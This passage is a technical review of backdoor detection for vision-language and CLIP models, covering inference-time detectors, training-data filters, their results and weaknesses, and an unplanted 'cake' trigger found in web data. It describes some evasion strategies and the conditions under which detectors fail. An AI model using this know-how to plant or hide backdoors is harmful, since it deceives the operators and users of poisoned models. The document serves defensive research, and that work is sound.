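A captioning or chat model gives no class scores, but its answers may still depend too little on the user's question. BackdoorIDS can sometimes get around the lack of scores by checking the model's image encoder. When the encoder of the LLaVA chat model contained Liu and Zhang's backdoor, BackdoorIDS caught 97% of triggered images, with a false-alarm rate of 24%. The check added 3.2 seconds per image to the 9.9 seconds the model took to answer. But it requires access to the encoder's embeddings, and it would probably miss a backdoor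 in the connecting layer or the language model.

Trap on Text instead changes the question. Rong, Huang and colleagues presented it at the 2026 AAAI conference in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*. They found that when an image contains a trigger, the model's attention shifts from the text to the image. If a backdoor makes the model refuse to answer, it will refuse whatever the question is.

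The detector replaces every token of the user's prompt with a random one, keeps the image and runs the model again. It then compares the two answers in two ways. It looks for a phrase of a minimum length that occurs in both, and it measures whether the model has become less certain. For the second check, it calculates the entropy of the probabilities for each possible next token and averages it over the *T* tokens of the answer *a*:

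$$H(a) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i} p_t^{(i)} \ln p_t^{(i)}$$

Here $p_t^{(i)}$ is the probability of vocabulary entry *i* at position *t*. The confidence gap is $|H(a) - H(\tilde a)|$, where $\tilde a$ is the answer to the random prompt. The detector flags an image if the two answers share a phrase and the gap is below a threshold.

As an invented example, suppose four tokens are possible at some position. If the model gives one of them a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. If it gives each of them 0.25, the entropy is 1.39. A clean model's entropy might rise from 0.17 to 1.39 when the question becomes nonsense, a gap of 1.22. The entropy of a model influenced by a trigger would stay near 0.17.

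Rong and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, LLaVA and InternVL, on poisoned versions of two sets of questions about pictures. The attacks aimed to make the models refuse to answer. They succeeded between 91% and 100% of the time without a defence, and Trap on Text reduced this to at most 0.3%. Accuracy on clean images never fell by more than 0.01 percentage points, so false alarms must have been very rare, unless they happened only on questions the model would have answered wrongly anyway. When 1% of the training data was poisoned instead of 10%, the attacks still succeeded up to 4.8% of the time despite the defence.

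The researchers also tried two ways of evading the detector. In one, the model varied the wording of its refusals, and the detector lowered the attack's success rate from 98% to 4% for a patch trigger. Since the detector checks confidence only after finding a shared phrase, the refusals must still have had some words in common. A more inventive attacker could avoid that overlap.

In the other, the backdoor needed both a pattern in the image and the word "banana" in the prompt. Trap on Text should have trouble here, because replacing the prompt removes the word and the second answer should be normal. It still reduced the attack's success rate from 32% to 4%. But the attack was weak even without a defense, so this is poor evidence that the detector can handle two-part triggers.

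Trap on Text is only partly a black-box method. It needs no weights or clean reference images, but its entropy calculation needs the probability of every possible token. An operator who receives only text can still look for phrases that appear in both answers, but this would cause more false alarms because a clean model may also name the same object twice. The method also needs a prompt it can change, so it can't check a captioning model that accepts only images. It may do worse when the prompt is a general request such as "describe this picture", because the image then determines most of the answer.

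With access to the model's internal attention weights, an operator needs no second answer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, measure the shift of attention directly. Their detector, CleanSight, calculates a ratio for each attention head, one of several that work in parallel in each layer:

$$S_h = \frac{\text{attention of head } h \text{ to the image}}{\text{attention of head } h \text{ to the prompt}}$$

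It does this in three of the model's middle layers, then compares the ratios with those for 200 clean examples. If $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of a head's ratio in the clean examples, the suspicion score is

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_h \left(\frac{S_h - \mu_h}{\sigma_h}\right)^2}$$

The threshold is the score that 99% of the clean examples stay below, which should give a false-alarm rate of about 1% on similar images. With only about ten clean examples, the rate was still under roughly 20%. CleanSight still lets the model answer when an image is flagged, but makes it ignore the parts of the image that receive abnormally high attention.

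Zhang and colleagues tested six attacks on four datasets of captions and questions. Nearly every attack succeeded more than 90% of the time without a defence, and none succeeded more than 5% of the time with CleanSight. Answer quality on clean images usually changed little, but it fell by 13 points in one test and rose by 11 in another, so the measurements are too noisy to confirm the false-alarm rate.

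Their main tests put the backdoor in the connecting layer. They assume that the operator can rule out changes to the image encoder and language model by comparing the files with the official release. This check is easy for any system built on a public model, but it doesn't help if the official release is compromised.

### Detectors that need only the text

Two detectors that Tran and Nguyen (2026) adapted from older methods in *Phantasia* can work from the model's sentences alone. Both detectors use perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A separate language model can calculate it, so the operator doesn't need token probabilities from the suspect model.

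The first detector, STRIP-P, blends the image with five others, as STRIP does, and measures the perplexity of each answer. The perplexity varies for a clean image because blending changes the picture's content, but it stays nearly constant when a trigger makes the model write the same sentence every time. STRIP-P separated almost all triggered images from clean ones for two known attacks. It may work on chat models because the triggers survive changes to the picture. On one of Zhang and colleagues' datasets, every attack still had a success rate above 98% after the images were blurred.

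ONION-R looks for words that don't belong in the answer. For each word $s_i$ in a sentence *s*, it calculates

$$F_i = \text{PPL}(s) - \text{PPL}(s \text{ without } s_i)$$

where PPL is the perplexity. A large positive value means that the sentence becomes more natural without the word. ONION-R removes such words and repeats the calculation until no clear outliers remain, which lets it remove whole phrases. It lowered the success rate of two attacks that insert a fixed phrase into captions from 98.2% to 1.8% and from 93.2% to 2.9%.

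Both methods depend on the attacker's choice of text. Tran and Nguyen designed a backdoor that evades them by making the model answer a different question about the same image, so its answers sound natural and vary from picture to picture. ONION-R would also have nothing to remove if a backdoor simply replaced "dog" with "cat" in a fluent caption.

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes Chain-of-Scrutiny, a check for text-only language models that has the model explain its answer and tests whether the explanation supports that answer. A similar check might work for chat models that accept images, but the tests so far have used only text.

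The easiest way to catch a plausible but wrong answer is to compare it with the image. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) proposes using an independent, clean vision-language model to check the suspect model's predictions. This check needs only the suspect model's answer, so it would suit a hosted classifier that returns only a label. The paper warns that general models do worse on specialised images, where a disagreement not caused by a backdoor could look like an attack. It also suggests CLIP as a possible auditor, but the operator would first need a copy without backdoors.

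## Checking image–caption pairs before training

An organisation that trains its own CLIP model can search the image–caption pairs for poisoned examples before it uses the model. Activation clustering would need changes to do this, because it sorts training images by class label and web captions don't have class labels. The best-studied alternative, by Huang and colleagues, looks for images with unusually distant neighbours in the embedding space. It separated poisoned from clean pairs almost perfectly in most of its original tests with one type of encoder. It was fairly accurate in one comparison published in 2026, but no better than chance on a simple patch attack in another published that year.

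### Activation clustering without class labels

Activation clustering splits the images with each label into two clusters and checks whether one is poisoned. CLIP's training images have captions instead of class labels, and a caption such as "our last evening at the harbour" doesn't put an image in any class. No one appears to have published a test of activation clustering on CLIP's caption data. Such a test would need a substitute for the labels, and each substitute would miss some attacks.

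Grouping pairs with identical captions would miss the most poisoned pairs. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) describes two common sources of poisoned captions: existing captions that mention the target, and CLIP's 80 prompt templates. If an attacker spreads 300 poisoned pairs evenly over 80 templates, each caption occurs only three or four times. Few genuine captions match a template word for word, so these groups would also contain hardly any clean images for comparison.

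Grouping pairs by a caption word, such as "banana", is closer to the original method because it puts triggered images in the same group as real banana images. But it would miss captions that describe the target without naming it. It would also spread the poisoned pairs across groups in the text backdoor from *ToxicTextCLIP*, which pairs images of the target class with captions from other categories and adds a trigger to each caption.

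A third option is to assign each image to the most similar prompt in a list. A clean encoder would usually group a triggered photograph of a ship with the other ships, regardless of its false caption. An encoder trained on the poisoned data would put it in the target's group, but only if the list includes the target. Assigning captions instead of images to the prompts would use the false caption, but the list would still have to include the target.

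Even when a group contains poisoned images, clustering might not separate them from the clean ones. Images grouped under "crane" could divide into birds and machines, with triggered images in both clusters. Clean groups can also cause false alarms, according to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026).

Low poisoning rates are another concern. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports that activation clustering found no separate cluster in an ordinary classifier with 0.4% poisoned data. However, grouping the pairs can raise the poisoned share within a group. If 230 of 2.3 million pairs (0.01%) are poisoned and all fall into a group with 2,300 clean pairs, they make up about 9% of that group.

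### How sparse neighbourhoods reveal poison

Huang and colleagues' method doesn't need groups. A model trained on poisoned data learns the trigger as a strong feature and places triggered images in a region of their own, far from clean images. Triggered images are so scarce that a random sample of the data will rarely contain more than one or two, so the nearest neighbours of a triggered image in that sample are distant clean images. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a triggered image in a sample of 1,024 has about a 90% chance of being the only one.

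The method has four steps:

1. Train a CLIP model on the untrusted data in the usual way.
2. Draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs and encode the images and captions with this model.
3. For each image, find the 16 nearest embeddings among the other images and the captions in the batch.
4. Calculate an outlier score from these distances, and remove the pairs with the highest scores.

The simplest score is the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour, written $k\text{-dist}(q)$ for an image *q*. A large distance can be normal in a thinly populated part of the space, so a second score compares it with the same distance for each neighbour. This is the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF):

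$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Here $NN_k(q)$ is the set of the *k* nearest neighbours of *q*. A score near 1 means that the area around the image is about as crowded as the areas around its neighbours.

Suppose *k* is 2 and the embeddings lie on a line, with clean images at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a triggered image at 10. The triggered image's two nearest neighbours are at 4 and 3, so its *k*-dist is 7. Those neighbours have *k*-dists of 2 and 1. The triggered image therefore has a SLOF of (7/2 + 7/1) / 2 = 5.25, while the clean image at 2 has a SLOF of 1.

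With two more triggered images at 10.1 and 10.2, each triggered image has the other two as its nearest neighbours, and their scores drop to between 0.5 and 1.5. The clean image at 4 has a score of 2, so it now looks more suspicious than any of the triggered images.

The third score, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), raises each ratio in the formula to the power of the neighbour's local intrinsic dimensionality. This number measures how quickly a growing circle around a point takes in more data. On a flat surface, doubling the radius takes in four times as many points, so squaring a ratio of distances gives a ratio of densities. SLOF in effect sets the dimensionality to 1 everywhere.

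### Results on Conceptual Captions

Huang and colleagues tested the method on the 2.3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions (CC3M) that they could still download. They trained CLIP models from scratch with either a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer as the image encoder, and usually made "banana" the target. For each attack, they looked for the lowest poisoning rate at which it still worked well.

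They compared their scores with three existing detectors. ABL flags pairs with a low loss early in training. Cognitive Distillation looks for the small part of an image that is enough to preserve the model's output. SafeCLIP, from *Better Safe than Sorry*, trains a model briefly and separates safe pairs from risky ones. The table shows AUROCs for the ResNet-50, and the last column shows DAO's result for the vision transformer.

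| Attack | Poisoned share, ResNet-50 | ABL | Cognitive Distillation | SafeCLIP | DAO | DAO, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Patch, correct captions | 0.07% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| WaNet (slight bending) | 0.1% | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Blended picture | 0.1% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
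| SIG (wave pattern) | 0.1% | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| BLTO (optimised trigger) | 0.1% | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Three triggers, one target | 0.1% | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| One chosen image, no trigger | 0.01% | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

ABL failed against nearly every attack, probably because a pair's loss in contrastive training also depends on the other pairs in the batch. Cognitive Distillation was almost as good as DAO with the ResNet-50, except when the attacker added the trigger only to images with correct captions. It was far less reliable with the vision transformer, where its AUROC for the patch trigger was 0.08.

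DAO also did worse with the vision transformer, where the simple *k*-dist was often better, with an AUROC of 0.997 for the blended picture. Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 to clean the data and then training any other encoder on what remains.

A detector may not need neighbourhoods to find triggered images. Isolation forest, a general outlier detector that doesn't use them, scored at least 0.94 on every attack with the ResNet-50. With that encoder, triggered images are apparently so unusual that several kinds of outlier test can find them.

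When DAO caught 95% of the patch examples, it also flagged 0.28% of the clean pairs. In a dataset of 2.3 million pairs, 230 of them poisoned, that would be about 219 correct detections and 6,400 false alarms.

The false alarms did little harm in the experiments. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained the model from scratch. The attack success rate fell to 0.6% or less for seven of nine attacks, but was still 9.6% for the photo filter and 15.0% for three triggers with several targets. Accuracy on ImageNet never fell by more than one percentage point. But it was only about 17% to begin with, so these results may not show how much accuracy a much stronger model would lose.

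### What the method costs and requires

Scoring CC3M took about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, compared with 4.1 hours for ABL and 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation. These times exclude training the model that supplies the embeddings, which must be done before the check and took about 100 GPU-hours, or roughly 25 hours on the same four GPUs. Retraining on the cleaned data after the check takes about as long again.

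The defender needs the training data and a model trained on it. The share of poisoned data must also be small enough for triggered images to look isolated. The next table gives AUROCs for the patch trigger at different poisoning rates and the average number of triggered images in a batch of 2,048.

| Poisoned share | Triggered images per batch | *k*-dist, *k* = 16 | DAO, *k* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
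| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1% | 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 102 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| 10% | 205 | 0.954 | 0.649 |

At 10%, a triggered image's nearest neighbors are other triggered images, so it doesn't look isolated, as in the example on a line. Raising *k* to 256 brought DAO's AUROC back to nearly 1.000, because the search then reached past the other triggered images. But isolation is only part of the explanation, since both scores still worked at 1% and 5%, where a typical batch already contained more than 16 triggered images. The triggered images must therefore have been more thinly spread than clean ones.

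Rates this high are unlikely in web data. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that poisoning 0.1% of a large dataset would cost about $10,000, compared with $10 for 0.01%. A company that fine-tunes CLIP on a small dataset from one supplier is more vulnerable, because the supplier could poison a much larger share at little cost.

The researchers also tried to evade their own detector by penalizing triggered images' SLOF scores during training, but detection improved slightly. This attack requires control of the training process, which someone who only plants web pages doesn't have. A more relevant test would use images designed to land in crowded parts of the embedding space.

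### Two later comparisons

The sparsity signal also worked on two other datasets in follow-up tests by Huang and colleagues, but results from other groups conflict. Chen, Li and colleagues, who designed the competing detector CASCADE, tested DAO on CC3M with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned. DAO's average AUROC over nine attacks was 0.929, and its lowest was 0.827, for an attack that keeps the captions correct.

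This comparison is weak evidence about exactly how good DAO is, because its figures have problems. DAO reportedly caught every patch example while flagging 2.06% of clean pairs, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.979, but the same table gives 0.953. Several figures for ABL and SafeCLIP also exactly match results that Huang and colleagues published for other poisoning rates.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result in *TraceGuard*. Across 19 attacks, Huang and colleagues' method caught an average of 7.4% of the poisoned examples. On the patch attack, it caught 4.8% of the poisoned examples and flagged 4.95% of the clean pairs, which is no better than flagging pairs at random.

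This poor result would make sense if the embeddings came from a clean pretrained model, as they do in TraceGuard. Such a model has never learned the trigger, so there is no reason to expect it to place triggered images far from the rest. Nine of the 19 attacks also targeted models that generate text, which Huang and colleagues did not design their method for. The test is a reason not to use the method with ready-made embeddings, but it may not contradict the original results.

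Newer attacks may be harder to filter. The poisoned pairs in *BadCLIP++* evaded three data filters better than those from the other attacks tested.

### Filters that compare the image with its caption

The oldest approach for CLIP is to remove pairs whose image and caption don't match. *CleanCLIP* encodes every pair with a separate pretrained CLIP and treats those with the lowest cosine similarity as poisoned. This filter, often called CLIPScore, needs no model trained on the suspect data. In tests by Li and colleagues, it caught 97% of the patch examples at a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, but only 26% of the BadCLIP++ examples and 1% of those from a concept-based attack, because these pairs look plausible.

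CASCADE adds a second test for captions that resemble each other. A captioning model first predicts a text embedding from the image. CASCADE measures the image's similarity to this predicted text and to its real caption, and takes the 100 pairs with the largest difference as probable poison. It then compares every uncertain caption with the captions of those 100 pairs. For each caption *t*, it calculates

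$$p(t) = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference captions at least as unusual as } t}{101}$$

where "unusual" means a low average similarity to the reference captions. If only three of the 100 are as unusual as a caption about a tractor, *p* is 4/101, or 0.04. At a threshold of 0.05, CASCADE keeps that pair as clean.

In theory, this rule lets through at most 5% of the poisoned pairs it tests. That limit assumes the reference captions are a fair sample of the poisoned ones, but CASCADE picks the most extreme pairs, and 2% to 8% of those were clean. Training on the filtered data lowered the average attack success rate from 80.4% to 0.12%. When attackers optimised the trigger to match the captions, and in two cases also varied the wording, the success rate was still between 8% and 11%. CASCADE also picks 100 reference pairs even when the dataset contains no poison.

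TraceGuard looks for relationships across many pairs, again without training on the suspect data. One of its six measures takes the ten images most similar to image *i* and asks whether their captions resemble its caption:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \cos(t_i, t_j)$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of those ten images and $t_i$ is the embedding of image *i*'s caption. A photograph of a ship with a caption about bananas scores low, because captions of similar photographs mention ships. Other measures make the same comparison in the opposite direction or check for phrases that recur suspiciously often.

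TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples on average, along with 5.4% of the clean ones. But a high detection rate did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard caught 91% of the *ToxicTextCLIP* examples, yet the attack success rate after training was 94.0%, compared with 93.1% without the filter. In a separate run, removing every poisoned example lowered the success rate to 1.6%, so the 9% that TraceGuard missed were enough to keep the attack working.

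Its results also vary with the dataset. In the main test, it found all the BadCLIP++ examples, which the published removal figures suggest made up about 0.3% of the data. When Li and colleagues resampled the data to vary the poisoning rate, it missed the poison at all four rates they tested below 5%. It also removed 5% to 10% of the data from clean single-source datasets and 20% from a clean mixture, so a high removal rate is not evidence of an attack.

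### A backdoor nobody planted

Huang and colleagues also ran DAO on CC3M without adding any poison and inspected the highest-scoring images by hand. Some were placeholders with the text "this image is no longer available", still paired with the captions of the missing pictures. Others were near-identical pictures, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They report that these appear 798 times, or about 0.03% of the dataset. That is three times the share an attacker needs for a patch backdoor.

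To check whether models had learned the cake as a trigger, the researchers adapted Neural Cleanse to search for a mask and a pattern that would move any image's embedding towards that of the cake caption. They tested their own CC3M model and a ResNet-50 model trained on a larger dataset, CC12M, and released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project. When added to ImageNet images, the recovered patterns succeeded 92.4% of the time on the first model and 98.9% on the second.

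Two control searches for a pattern that would make images match "a photo of great white shark" produced patterns that succeeded 45.4% and 13.1% of the time.

The shark searches are a weaker control than they appear because they started from random colours, while the search for the cake pattern started from a real picture of the cake, with a mask that covered the entire image. So the cake search began with an image that already matched its caption. Starting the shark searches from a photograph of a shark would have been fairer. The count of 798 comes from CC3M, so it doesn't show how often the OpenCLIP model saw the cake. The evidence suggests an unintentional backdoor in both models, but it doesn't rule out an ordinary strong association between a picture and its caption.

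If the cake pattern is a backdoor, caption filters would have trouble finding it because the cake captions are correct. The pattern also weakens any method that relies on a clean reference model. OpenAI's text encoder has a trigger-like feature that nobody planted too, and two models that learned from the same web pages may share such a weakness. A detector that looks for behaviour the reference model lacks would then miss it.

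Some methods may still work when the reference model has a backdoor. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP to find poisoned images in an ordinary classifier's training data. It reports that this removed the classifier's backdoor even when CLIP had one, and that CLIP's backdoor did not transfer to the classifier. A backdoor shared by the reference model and the suspect data would be harder to handle. An examiner could look for such a backdoor by running an outlier detector on the reference model's training data, but OpenAI has never published the data for its CLIP models.
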